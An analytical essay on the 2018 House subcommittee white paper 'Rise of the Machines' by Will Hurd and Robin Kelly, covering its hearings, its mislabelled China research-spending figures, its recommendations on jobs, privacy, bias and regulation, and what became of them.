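# The 2018 House report "Rise of the Machines" on artificial intelligence and US policy

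## The hearings and the report that came out of them

*Rise of the Machines* (2018), by Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, is a 15-page white paper on United States policy toward artificial intelligence (AI). Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018. They released the report on 25 September. They mainly argued that the United States led the world in AI but could lose that lead, and should spend more federal money on research to keep it. They also discussed jobs, privacy, biased algorithms and the use of AI for attacks and disinformation. Their examples are of software built for particular tasks, such as translating text or spotting a broken wrist.

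### The subcommittee and the standing of its paper

The Subcommittee on Information Technology was one of six under the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which monitors how the federal government works. The *Rules of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2017) gave the subcommittee oversight jurisdiction over emerging technologies, privacy, cybersecurity, federal computer purchasing, intellectual property and telecommunications. On its own, it could hold hearings, question officials and offer advice. Unlike the Subcommittee on Government Operations, it had no standing legislative jurisdiction, so it could work on a bill only when the committee's chairman referred one to it.

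Republicans held the House, so Hurd was chairman and Kelly was ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Hurd had a computer science degree and joked at the first hearing that he would be the man for the job if AI ran on Fortran 77, an old programming language. Kelly had sponsored the Connected Government Act, which passed the House 423 to 0 and became law in January 2018. The two got on, and in April Hurd introduced her as "the woman, the myth, the legend".

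A white paper of this kind makes nonbinding recommendations and ranks below a formal committee report. Under the rules of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, the full committee had to approve an investigative or oversight report by majority vote before it could be printed. Members were entitled to see the text at least three working days beforehand, and those who disagreed could attach dissenting views.

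Nothing on record suggests that Hurd and Kelly's paper went through any of this, or that the subcommittee held its own vote. In its official account of the two-year Congress, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2019) wrote that the two members "released a white paper", and its summary of the subcommittee's AI work lists hearings and that release but no vote. The committee's press release, *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also credits the pair. The paper has their names on the cover, no House report number and no dissent.

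The report's wording makes its status unclear, because Hurd and Kelly repeatedly write that "the Subcommittee recommends" something. Federal Times' *Members of Congress look to make AI a priority* (2018) presented the paper as an argument by two members of Congress, while HPCwire, a trade publication on high-performance computing, wrote that the subcommittee itself had given its view. Federal Times was closer to the procedural facts. The report is best read as the agreed view of the chairman and the ranking member, which gave it some political weight in a divided Congress but did not commit their colleagues to it.

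### February: what AI is

Hurd opened the Game Changers hearings on 14 February 2018. According to that day's notice, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), the purpose was to increase understanding of AI and discuss its uses, the barriers to adopting it, and what the government might gain or risk by using it.

Four witnesses came from outside government. Amir Khosrowshahi was chief technology officer of the AI products group at the chipmaker Intel. Ian Buck ran the data-centre business of Nvidia, whose graphics processors researchers use to train AI systems. Charles Isbell was a professor and associate dean of computing at Georgia Tech. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Six of the subcommittee's twelve members attended, and Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky sat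 in as a guest.

Hurd said at the start that he wanted the members to understand, by the end of the series, what the country would have to do to "remain the world leader" in AI (transcript, House Subcommittee on Information Technology, *Game Changers*, 2018). He was also keen for the government to use AI to defend infrastructure and to do more with less money.

Kelly spent most of her opening statement on bias and on who builds these systems. She said that banks were using AI to decide on loans, agencies to decide on benefits, and courts to decide whether to release people. She cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that some judges used to predict reoffending. It found that the software was twice as likely to label black defendants as higher risk when they did not go on to reoffend. She connected this to the workforce. By her figures, women made up 11 percent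 of computer science engineers, and African Americans and Hispanics together held 11 percent of technology jobs against 27 percent of the population. She argued that biased data produces biased conclusions, and that a more varied group of developers is more likely to notice gaps in the data and fill them.

Isbell gave an example of bias from the 1990s, when he worked in an AI laboratory and a friend complained that he was breaking everyone's face recognition software. The researchers had built it on pictures of people with much lighter skin and had not noticed that assumption until he arrived. Buck also attributed bias to the data and thought that a careful data scientist could trace it. Etzioni agreed that bias was a problem but said that a demand for bias-free technology would fail. Human judges are biased too, he said, so the sensible test is whether a system does better than people do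 now.

Isbell and Etzioni also differed over transparency. Isbell wanted outsiders to be able to see what kind of data went into an algorithm, and he wanted the system to be able to explain its output. A doctor ought to know, he said, if a program for detecting heart attacks had been trained mostly on data from men. Etzioni warned against requiring such transparency by law. He asked the members which diagnostic system they would choose for their own child, a highly transparent one that was 80 percent accurate or a more opaque one that was 99 percent accurate. Hurd and Kelly later quoted Isbell at length on this point but left out Etzioni's dilemma.

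### March: what the agencies were doing

The 7 March hearing covered the federal government's own work on AI and how agencies could use it to serve the public better. Hurd admitted that he had expected to find little going on. The four officials who testified described a good deal of research and some small, practical projects (House Subcommittee on Information Technology, *Game Changers*, vol. 2, 2018).

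John Everett worked for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, which had supported more than 50 AI programmes since the 1960s. He divided the field's history into two waves. In the first, programmers wrote knowledge as rules, which worked until there were too many exceptions. The second wave is machine learning, in which an algorithm extracts patterns from large amounts of data. It cannot provide reasons for its conclusions, and it can make serious errors when an image is altered in ways too small for a person to see.

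James Kurose, of the National Science Foundation, said his agency had put more than $120 million into core AI research in fiscal year 2017 and was testing AI to help its staff choose reviewers for grant proposals. Keith Nakasone, of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, described a tool that checks whether agencies' published requests for bids comply with regulations. Douglas Maughan, from the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security, described a machine-learning system that could block more than 120,000 unwanted phone calls a month and might protect emergency call centres from being swamped.

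Kelly used her time to attack the Trump administration's proposed cuts to civilian research and its hostility to immigrants, and showed a slide comparing American and Chinese research spending. Hurd told the panel that he was already persuaded on research funding and on opening up government data, and asked what agencies could use immediately. Everett answered cautiously that agencies should start with the problem they have, then consider whether AI would help, counting the cost over the system's whole life.

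### April: what government should do

The last hearing, on 18 April, turned to policy. Its stated purpose was to weigh the merits and drawbacks of a government role in dealing with bias, ethics, privacy, transparency and global competitiveness. The hearing notice, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), named the government's proper role as the central question of the series.

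Gary Shapiro spoke for the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body of 2,200 companies, and asked for light regulation. Jack Clark spoke for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. He thought existing regulatory tools were too slow for the technology, and wanted shared norms among researchers and a large government effort to measure AI's progress. Terah Lyons directed the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded with academic and civil-society groups to work out good practice. Ben Buchanan was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, where he studied cybersecurity and AI.

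Kelly asked mostly about privacy that day. News had just broken that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Buchanan told her an organisation that cannot protect data should not collect it, and he used coins to explain one safeguard, differential privacy.

Suppose someone asks every member of Congress whether they have committed a crime. Each member privately flips a coin. On heads the member answers truthfully; on tails the member flips again and lets the second coin choose the answer. A single "yes" proves nothing, because it may have come from the coin, but the total can still be used to estimate the share of offenders. The second coin produces a "yes" from about a quarter of all members, and the truthful answers add half the true share of offenders. If 30 percent say yes, subtracting 25 and doubling the remainder gives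 a true figure of about 10 percent. According to the third volume of the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's *Game Changers* (2018), Kelly and Hurd each told the room that they had committed no crime.

At least eight of the twelve witnesses over the three days worked for organisations that fund AI research, carry it out or sell the hardware for it. None came from a trade union or a civil-rights group, though the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, submitted a written statement. Hurd and Kelly later noted that all the witnesses supported more money for research. Given who the witnesses were, their agreement is weaker evidence for increasing funding than it may seem.

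### From testimony to text

Hurd promised in April that the subcommittee would publish a summary with recommended steps "in the coming weeks", but it took five months. Republican and Democratic staff worked on it together, meeting experts from universities, companies and government and reading existing studies. They did no research of their own. The 69 footnotes mostly cite the hearings, government documents, consultancy and academic studies, and news articles.

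Hurd and Kelly open with four findings. AI is an immature technology, and many of its abilities are new. It affects the workforce, but whether for better or worse "remains to be seen". It needs massive amounts of data, and using that data may invade privacy or perpetuate bias even when the purpose is good. Finally, it could disrupt every sector of society in both expected and unexpected ways. Hurd and Kelly base their call for federal action on the breadth of this possible disruption.

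"Rise of the Machines" defines AI loosely, as "computational technology that works and reacts in humanlike ways". It is hard to say what this excludes, and the report counts among current uses of AI the robotics that helped an Ohio crime laboratory clear a backlog of untested rape kits. Its distinction between narrow and general AI is more useful. Narrow AI does one specific task, such as the algorithm, cleared by the Food and Drug Administration in May 2018, that helps radiologists find wrist fractures. General AI can do more than one task and move between tasks by reasoning. No example existed yet, but one would be a single program that read the X-ray, explained the result to the patient in Spanish and then worked out a rehabilitation plan, applying what it had learned from each job to the next. Kurose had described general AI similarly in March, when he told the House Subcommittee on Information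 Technology that it was about transferring what a system learns in one setting to another. This is a lower bar than matching people at everything they do. Hurd and Kelly state that their examples concern narrow AI.

After these preliminaries, the report has about three pages on American leadership, about five on the challenges of workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use, and two on how the government should respond. Most of the recommendations appear at the end of the relevant passages, and there is no numbered list of them.

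This plan reflects both members' interests. The part on leadership answers the question Hurd posed in February. The part on challenges closely follows Kelly's opening statements and cites the same sources: the ProPublica investigation, a McKinsey estimate that up to a third of American and German workers might need new occupations, an Oxford estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk, and a warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks from a study OpenAI co-wrote. Hurd had raised most of the same worries in April, so he and Kelly differed in emphasis.

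In their conclusion, Hurd and Kelly ask every congressional committee to examine what AI will do within its own field. To show how little Congress had done, they count six hearings on AI to date, three of them their own. Senate Commerce subcommittees had held one in 2016 and another on 12 December 2017, the latter published as the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). Two House Science subcommittees had held the sixth on 26 June 2018. The staff memo for that hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), listed the difference between narrow and general intelligence among the topics for members to understand. Hurd's subcommittee held a hearing entitled "Countering China" the morning after the report came out.

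## The case for American leadership and the mistaken China figure

Hurd and Kelly based their recommendations on the need to keep the United States ahead in AI. Hurd had opened the February hearing by telling the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that dominance in AI was "a guaranteed leg up in the realm of geopolitics and economics".

*Rise of the Machines* argues that the United States has led the world in AI partly because its government spent heavily on research. It says this lead is no longer secure, because public research money has since stagnated while China's spending has grown fast. It warns that if an authoritarian country such as China or Russia took the lead, the United States could lose its edge in cybersecurity, armies might use autonomous weapons with less restraint, and the American economy would suffer. It concludes that the federal government should raise research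 spending steadily.

### Public money and the American lead

Hurd and Kelly illustrate the government's past commitment with the $497 billion that the United States spent on research and development in 2015, more than any other country. But that total includes public and private spending in every field, so it is a poor measure of public funding and doesn't show how much went to AI. The federal government paid for only 24 percent of it, or roughly $119 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In 1964, its share had been 67 percent.

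"Rise of the Machines" quotes two witnesses to support its claim that public money had stagnated, but gives no figures. Ian Buck of Nvidia said that government research had been "relatively flat" while other governments were increasing theirs. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel said that federal funding was "not keeping pace with the rest of the industrialized world". His remark was narrower than the report makes it look, because he was talking about basic science at universities and the graduates it trains (*Testimony of Dr. Amir Khosrowshahi*, 2018). He did not mention AI budgets or China in that passage.

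Both men also represented companies that sold AI hardware. According to TOP500's *Intel, NVIDIA Call for Government Support of AI*, Nvidia was the dominant supplier and Intel wanted to be. The two men may have been right about research budgets, but Hurd and Kelly needed budget figures to show it.

*Rise of the Machines* also compares flat US government research spending with China's total research spending, which includes what Chinese companies spend. The comparable American figure, total US research spending, rose from $269 billion in 2000 to $497 billion in 2015, not adjusted for inflation, according to the National Science Foundation's *2018 Digest* (2018).

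On 7 September 2018, however, less than three weeks before the report came out, DARPA announced that it would put more than $2 billion into a programme called AI Next and its existing AI programmes. The money was for "third wave" systems that can adapt to changing situations, which neither hand-written rules nor the machine learning of 2018 did well. Hurd and Kelly welcomed this as progress. They did not say what period the $2 billion covered or how much of it was new, so a reader cannot tell how far it changed the trend of flat funding.

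### What losing the lead would cost

On cybersecurity, Hurd and Kelly relied on the testimony of Harvard researcher Ben Buchanan. They reasoned that AI would probably change both attack and defence, so the United States had to stay competitive to avoid losing any decisive advantage to another state. The premise is reasonable, but they did not explain how large a research lead would have to be to make American networks safer, or how the benefits of that lead would reach the agencies and companies that run them.

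The passage on autonomous weapons makes a stronger claim with less evidence. Hurd and Kelly wrote that authoritarian governments "have not been focused on the ethical implications of AI in warfare" and would probably lack guidelines against more aggressive uses. They argued that if such governments led in AI, AI weapons might be less likely to comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and others in war. Their only source was a web page on autonomous weapons from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They cited no Russian or Chinese military document and did not describe American rules for comparison.

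*Rise of the Machines* also does not explain how American research would restrain a weapon that someone else builds. Hurd offered an explanation when Axios, which had received the report before publication, interviewed him for *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China*. He argued that the country that moved first would set international norms and standards, and he wanted those to reflect "free-market, western, liberal thinking". This makes the argument more coherent, but it now depends on diplomacy as well as research, because other governments would have to accept the norms.

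The economic case has the same weakness. The report's examples are software that could help radio users share crowded frequencies and a General Services Administration pilot that checks vendors' offers against government databases. These suggest that AI is useful, but they don't show that a country must be first in AI to benefit from it, since businesses and agencies can also use technology from abroad. Khosrowshahi said in his written testimony that AI policy was "not a zero sum game" and that good policies in several countries could reinforce one another. Hurd and Kelly quoted his complaint about funding but omitted these remarks.

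### How research spending became AI spending

The best-known number in the report came from the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation and advises the president and Congress. On 7 February 2018 the National Science Board (2018) published a one-sentence statement that it expected China to pass the United States "in R&D investments" by the end of the year if current trends continued. Below the sentence was a chart titled "Gross Expenditures on R&D", in which the Board had drawn a straight line through each country's past spending and extended both lines. Neither the sentence nor the chart mentions AI.

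Hurd and Kelly correctly report the forecast as one about research and development. But at the top of the next page, they mistakenly write that a chart on the same page as the forecast "shows China's rapidly growing investment in AI". The Chinese figures on the page with the forecast cover all kinds of research, from medicine to aircraft. The text gives no figure for Chinese spending on AI and never predicts when China would catch up in it.

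Journalists supplied the date. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, ran the headline *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn*. The article underneath referred only to "research investment", so the headline writer had turned a forecast about money into one about technical ability. The technology site The Next Web changed more. Its article *China will outspend US on AI research by end of 2018* (2018) applied the forecast to AI research in the headline and to *federal* AI research in the text. It also credited the forecast to "an earlier congressional report", although the Board is not part of Congress.

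Members of the Board had seen the danger of a simple message. Its chair, Maria Zuber, told Eos, a magazine for earth and space scientists, in January that "the sky isn't falling". When the Board met in May, members discussed the unusually wide attention to the 2018 edition of its statistics and attributed it partly to interest in the figures on China. *National Science Board Reflects on Role in Spotlighting China's R&D Rise* (Ambrose, 2018) reported that Robert Groves, a statistician at Georgetown University, feared inexperienced readers would see only a contest between nations. He said of the graph of China's rise, "It's just one chart, and it's much more complicated than that."

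Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, criticised the confusion of total research with AI research at a June 2019 hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recorded in *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). The commission reports to Congress, where the error began.

### "Up 200 percent"

The report contains a second error about China, and this one weakens its own case. Citing the Board's statistics, Hurd and Kelly wrote that China's research funding was "up 200 percent from 2000 to 2015". In the National Science Foundation table drawn from those statistics, it rose from $33.0 billion to $408.8 billion, an increase of about 1,140 percent.

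The growth rate supports the same conclusion. The National Science Board's *The Rise of China in Science and Engineering* (2018) put China's average growth at 18 percent a year over the period. At that rate, spending grows about twelvefold in fifteen years (1.18^15 ≈ 12). Tripling in fifteen years would require growth of less than 8 percent a year, and China had already tripled its 2000 spending by 2006.

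Inflation does not explain the difference. Asia Times (2018) quoted the Board's inflation-adjusted growth rates of 18.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2010 and 12.0 percent a year from 2010 to 2015, which compound to about a ninefold increase over the 15 years. Hurd and Kelly made China's growth look far smaller than it was, and Roll Call repeated their figure.

### What China was spending on AI

Fifteen months after the report, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a better estimate of Chinese AI spending in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. China's published accounts have no line for AI research, so they estimated AI's share of government research spending from individual projects. They searched the grants of China's largest funder of basic research for terms such as "machine learning" and concluded that AI made up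 1 to 3 percent of the money. They estimated a share of 3 to 10 percent from calls for proposals in a large applied research programme. They then applied these shares to the government's overall research budget and added a much rougher guess for the military.

The estimate for 2018 was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had little confidence in the details, so they asked readers to take away only the order of magnitude, "a few billion dollars". They were more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions, contrary to what some American commentators believed. An Air Force general had estimated in July 2018 that China's spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and others had repeated the figure as if it were public research money.

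They cited US plans to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research and about $4 billion at the Pentagon in fiscal year 2020, and concluded that China's government was probably not spending dramatically more. The comparison slightly favors the United States, because the Pentagon figure had been only about $1.4 billion a year earlier. China's government may well have been ahead in 2018. If so, The Next Web's claim happened to be correct, though the Board's forecast did not support it.

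### Whether the forecast came true

The Board's forecast about total research spending came true six years late. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) estimates that China first passed the United States in 2024. In 2022 the United States still spent more, $923 billion to China's $812 billion. The table below combines this edition's figures with the older National Science Foundation figures, all adjusted for price differences between the two countries.

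| Year | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 268.6 | 33.0 | 12% |
| 2015 | 496.6 | 408.8 | 82% |
| 2024 | 1,009 | 1,028 | 102% |

The forecast depended heavily on which growth trend continued. If both countries had kept up their average growth from 2010 to 2015, China would have caught up a little over two years after 2015, well before the Board's deadline. But Chinese growth was slowing. At the 2015 rates of about 10 percent for China and 4 percent for the United States, China would have caught up in 2019. American spending then grew faster, at roughly 8 percent a year between 2015 and 2024. That rate is approximate because statisticians revise these series between editions.

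Even for 2024, whether China outspent the United States on research depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. Statisticians usually use purchasing power parity, a rate based on what each currency buys at home. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026) currently uses a rate of about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, which puts China's spending at 102 percent of America's. The 2020 rate of 4 yuan would put it at 90 to 95 percent, and market exchange rates would put it at about half. The OECD prefers purchasing power parity for such comparisons but warns that the available rates are based on the prices of goods and services in general, which may not match the cost of research.

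These totals don't measure who leads in AI. Patents are a more direct measure, but the results are mixed. Inventors in China received the most international AI patents of any country in 2024, according to the National Science Board. In many advanced technologies, though, a larger share of American inventors' patents were among the most cited, which suggests that later inventors found them more useful.

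*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, concluded that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments as of early 2025. But American AI companies received far more private investment than Chinese ones. By the Board's count, American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research in 2023 alone, many times what either government was spending when Hurd and Kelly wrote.

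### The argument without the figure

With the chart's label corrected, Hurd and Kelly still have good evidence, better than they realised, that China was becoming a research power, but almost none about the two countries' spending on AI. Their arguments about the harms they feared do not depend on the chart, but those arguments never clearly linked a research lead to the benefits they expected from it.

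There is a stronger argument for more public research money, one that doesn't depend on the US being in a race. William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told Axios that the report failed to say where the money should go. He would have spent it on basic research, which companies often neglect, and on reducing AI's potential harms to society. Khosrowshahi had asked for something similar. The federal government was the main funder of American basic research, providing 44 percent of the money in 2015, according to AIP, compared with 24 percent of all research spending.

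China was a poor reason for alarm about basic research. Its total research spending was catching up with that of the United States, but only 5 percent went to basic research, against 17 percent in the United States, according to the National Science Board. That comes to about $20 billion against $84 billion in 2015. The greater risk to basic research was that Washington would stop paying for it. In 2025 the US government's research budget fell by 7.9 percent after inflation, according to the OECD.

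## What the report recommended and what became of it

Besides requesting research money, Hurd and Kelly addressed four challenges from the hearings (jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use) and set out how the government should approach regulation. Congress acted on the report's most specific request within four months. The outcome of the vaguer ones is harder to trace, because it is often unclear what would have counted as carrying them out.

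### Jobs

Hurd and Kelly quote a 2013 Oxford study as finding that "about 47 percent of total U.S. employment is at risk". The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne asked in that study which occupations computers could technically take over, perhaps within a decade or two. With other researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on the skills each one requires. The 47 percent is the share of American workers in occupations that the model rated more than 70 percent likely to be automatable. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many of those people would lose their jobs, which also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and the new work that automation creates.

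The report contrasts this with a 2018 OECD figure of 14 percent, which measures much the same thing with finer data. The OECD's researchers used a survey of the tasks individual workers did in 32 countries, so two people with the same job title could get different scores. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations also persuade, advise or teach others, which machines did badly, so fewer jobs passed the 70 percent threshold. This figure is not a forecast of job losses either. Hurd and Kelly nevertheless present it as evidence that AI can "improve and increase jobs", although a lower estimate of the jobs at risk does not show whether AI will create new ones.

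Hurd and Kelly had better support in a Deloitte study of 140 years of British census data, which found that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. But a gain over that long a period does little for someone who has just been laid off. They left out Ben Buchanan's testimony at the April hearing about research, which he recalled was by MIT economists, in which new jobs did not quickly replace the lost ones.

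*Rise of the Machines* recommended that federal, state and local agencies talk more with employers, unions and educators about retraining, and that the federal government invest more in training its current and future staff. It named no programme, sum or group of workers. Nextgov's article on the report's release, *Hurd, Kelly*, pointed out that the report gave no steps for bringing AI skills into government.

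"Rise of the Machines" leaves out a more useful idea from the hearings, which was to study how automation affects jobs. Jack Clark of OpenAI said in April that he had no good economic model of how many jobs a new industrial robot would remove from a manufacturing region, and that without one the government could not target its retraining money well. The report also does not mention the AI JOBS Act, a bill Intel had backed in February that would have had the Labor Department study the question.

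### Privacy

The report takes its three privacy risks from Buchanan: hackers may steal personal data, the people who hold it may misuse it, and a company may collect it for one purpose and use it for another. The main example is the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed the data of about 145.5 million Americans. Hurd and Kelly also ask what happens to the hours of conversation that a smart speaker picks up, since police had already begun to request such recordings.

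The Equifax breach is a weak example of a danger from AI. Oren Etzioni told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that several human errors caused the breach, and suggested stronger penalties for carelessness with data. Charles Isbell said at the same hearing that the main problem was how freely people share data, and that AI was a secondary one because it only finds the connections faster.

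Hurd and Kelly asked federal agencies to review how existing privacy laws apply to AI and update their regulations where necessary. This is sensible, but an agency can only regulate within the powers Congress has given it, and the statutes the report lists cover particular areas such as health records, children's data and banking. A review also wouldn't change companies' incentives. Buchanan had recommended processing data on a person's own device, so that no company needs to gather it in one place. When Kelly asked why so few companies did this, Buchanan told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that the method took great technical skill and that some companies wanted the data because their business depended on it. Congress considered general privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither.

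### Bias and the ProPublica dispute

The report's evidence on bias is the 2016 ProPublica investigation of sentencing software, which Kelly had cited in February. Hurd and Kelly write that the investigation "found the algorithm the systems relied upon was racially biased and inaccurate" and do not mention that anyone disagreed.

ProPublica found that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, Northpointe's software had labelled 45 percent of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants. Northpointe responded that the label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, because 63 percent of the black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants it labelled higher risk did reoffend.

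Both sets of figures are correct, and a made-up example shows how they can be. Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 25 of the 100 in another. In each group, the software flags 80 percent of the future reoffenders, and two-thirds of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 60 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of the 50 who don't reoffend. In the second, it flags 30 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 13 percent of the 75 who don't reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a defendant who won't reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

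Soon after ProPublica published its analysis, researchers proved that this conflict is general. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both cannot also have the same rates of false positives and false negatives in each group. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and the data cannot settle that, particularly as "reoffending" here means a new arrest or charge, which depends partly on whom the police watch. Buchanan had made a similar point in April, when he said that much of the work of detecting bias is defining it first.

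Hurd and Kelly also misstate ProPublica's finding. In ProPublica's data, most of the black defendants whom the software labelled high risk went on to commit another crime, but Hurd and Kelly write that these defendants did not.

"Rise of the Machines" recommended that federal, state and local agencies make sure that the algorithms behind consequential decisions about people are "accountable and inspectable". The word "inspectable" comes from Isbell, who had asked for open training data and for algorithms that can explain their output. Etzioni had argued against requiring this by law, using the example of a choice between a transparent system with 80 percent accuracy and an opaque one with 99 percent. Buchanan partly agreed with him. He valued explanations highly where bias was a concern, but thought a patient might not care how a program found a cancer so long as it did so very well.

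Etzioni's example is persuasive for medicine, where doctors can later check whether a diagnosis was right. It works less well for the courts. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have reoffended, so nobody can be sure that the opaque system is right 99 percent of the time. Even in medicine, a high average can hide a system that fails women because it learned mostly from men. His example also addresses only the second half of Isbell's request, since an agency can publish what data a system learned from, and test its results for each group, even if nobody can explain a single decision. In April, Clark suggested a test of this kind, in which a public service would be tried on the least represented people in a city to see how well it works for them. The recommendation would have been stronger if Hurd and Kelly had separated these two demands and said who should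 inspect the systems.

### Malicious use

The report sorts deliberate misuse into three categories borrowed from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 study that OpenAI wrote with several universities and nonprofits. Threats to digital security include cyberattacks that reach more devices and people at once. Threats to physical security include attacks on or with drones and self-driving cars. Threats to political security include propaganda, faked video and surveillance. Hurd and Kelly worried most about political threats. They expected AI to make Russian disinformation more convincing through "deepfakes", videos of people saying things they never said, and to find the people most likely to believe it.

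The report's other evidence is weaker. "Rise of the Machines" cites a poll in which 62 percent of security experts expected AI-assisted cyberattacks within a year, but Cylance, which ran the poll at a hackers' conference, sold AI-based security products. The report also describes researchers who used stickers to make self-driving cars misread stop signs. The researchers had fooled image-recognition software and had not tested the stickers on a self-driving car in traffic.

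Hurd and Kelly write that AI can increase the severity of cyberattacks "exponentially" but say almost nothing about defence. Clark and Buchanan had both testified that nobody yet knew whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Ian Buck of Nvidia had described a start-up that claimed to catch over 90 percent of malicious software with AI, compared with 62 percent for the best existing products.

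Malicious use of AI is the only one of the four challenges for which "Rise of the Machines" makes no recommendation. The passage on it ends by saying that the government must consider how people could use AI to do harm and prepare to limit that harm. The executive summary leaves the subject out.

### How to regulate

Hurd and Kelly want regulators to ask first whether existing law already covers the risk that an AI product poses to public safety or consumers, and if so, whether it addresses that risk adequately. The government should consider changing or adding to the law only where it has a gap or falls short. One of Etzioni's examples was a talking Barbie that records what a child tells it. A regulator would start with the existing law on children's online privacy and propose a new rule only if that law did not protect the child well enough.

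"Rise of the Machines" also says that, "at minimum", a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products should come before any new regulation. It does not say who decides when agreement is wide enough, or what to do about a serious harm in the meantime. A company that dislikes a proposed rule could delay it by disputing the measurements.

"Rise of the Machines" bases its approach on the internet policy of the 1990s, when the government preferred private action to public regulation. It cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as laws that set a general framework without managing the details, and quotes President Clinton's order to "do nothing that undermines the capacity of emerging technologies". It doesn't consider the drawbacks of that policy, under which Facebook had grown, although the company's handling of personal data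 took up much of the April hearing.

Industry witnesses had asked for much the same. Intel's Amir Khosrowshahi urged Congress to use "a light touch", and Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association called light-touch regulation part of "a winning formula". Etzioni liked the phrase too, but he wanted federal rules for self-driving cars and for toys that talk to children. Shapiro conceded that industries sometimes set their own standards because they fear government action. The report does not discuss this reason to keep the threat of regulation credible.

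### The open data law

The report's clearest request was for the Senate to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which the House had approved in 2017. The bill required agencies to list their data and to publish what was not sensitive in formats that computers can read. Intel and Nvidia had both asked for open government data, because AI systems learn from it. On the day the report came out, Hurd told reporters that the Senate was unlikely to act that year. The Senate did pass the bill that December, as part of a larger law on the use of evidence in policymaking, and President Trump signed it on 14 January 2019.

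Hurd and Kelly had also asked the administration to carry out the law "as quickly as possible", but it did not. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, had until July 2019 to tell them how to compile their inventories. GAO, the audit office of Congress, recorded that OMB missed the deadline, and again called for guidance in *Open Data* (2021). OMB issued it in January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. In the guidance, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, Young (2025) gave innovation in AI as one reason for opening the data.

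Agencies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish full inventories. FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026) reported that the chair of the council of federal data officers expected many to need longer. *State of the Evidence Act in 2026* (Ma et al., 2026), from the nonprofit Data Foundation, found that only six of the 24 largest agencies had a current open data plan in late October.

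Listing data in an inventory also does not guarantee access to it. The federal catalogue only links to data on agencies' own websites, and the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) warned that data could disappear as those sites change. By October 2026, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* had 375 entries for datasets, parts of datasets and tools that agencies had ended or removed since January 2025.

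There is little evidence that the report got the law passed. The House had approved the bill ten months before the report appeared, Intel was already lobbying for it in February, and Hurd did not expect the Senate to act.

### Money, standards and prizes

Hurd and Kelly called for a "steady increase" in federal research spending, partly on the basis of the mislabelled China chart. Civilian agencies' spending on AI research roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022, to $1.7 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. But the recommendation covered research in general, and the government's total research budget shrank in 2025.

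The report also described the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, as important to writing standards for AI. In February 2019 President Trump ordered NIST to plan the government's part in that work, and in 2023 it published a framework that helps organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. The framework is voluntary and sets no threshold that systems must meet, so it is not the agreed measure of safety that Hurd and Kelly wanted before any new regulation. As of 2025, NIST's work on AI standards was still voluntary, and the administration had renamed the agency's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

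Trump's order came less than five months after the report and, much like it, covered research, data, standards and training. This is weak evidence that the report influenced the order, because officials were already working on AI. Hurd and Kelly noted that the White House had held an AI summit in May 2018 and set up a committee on the subject.

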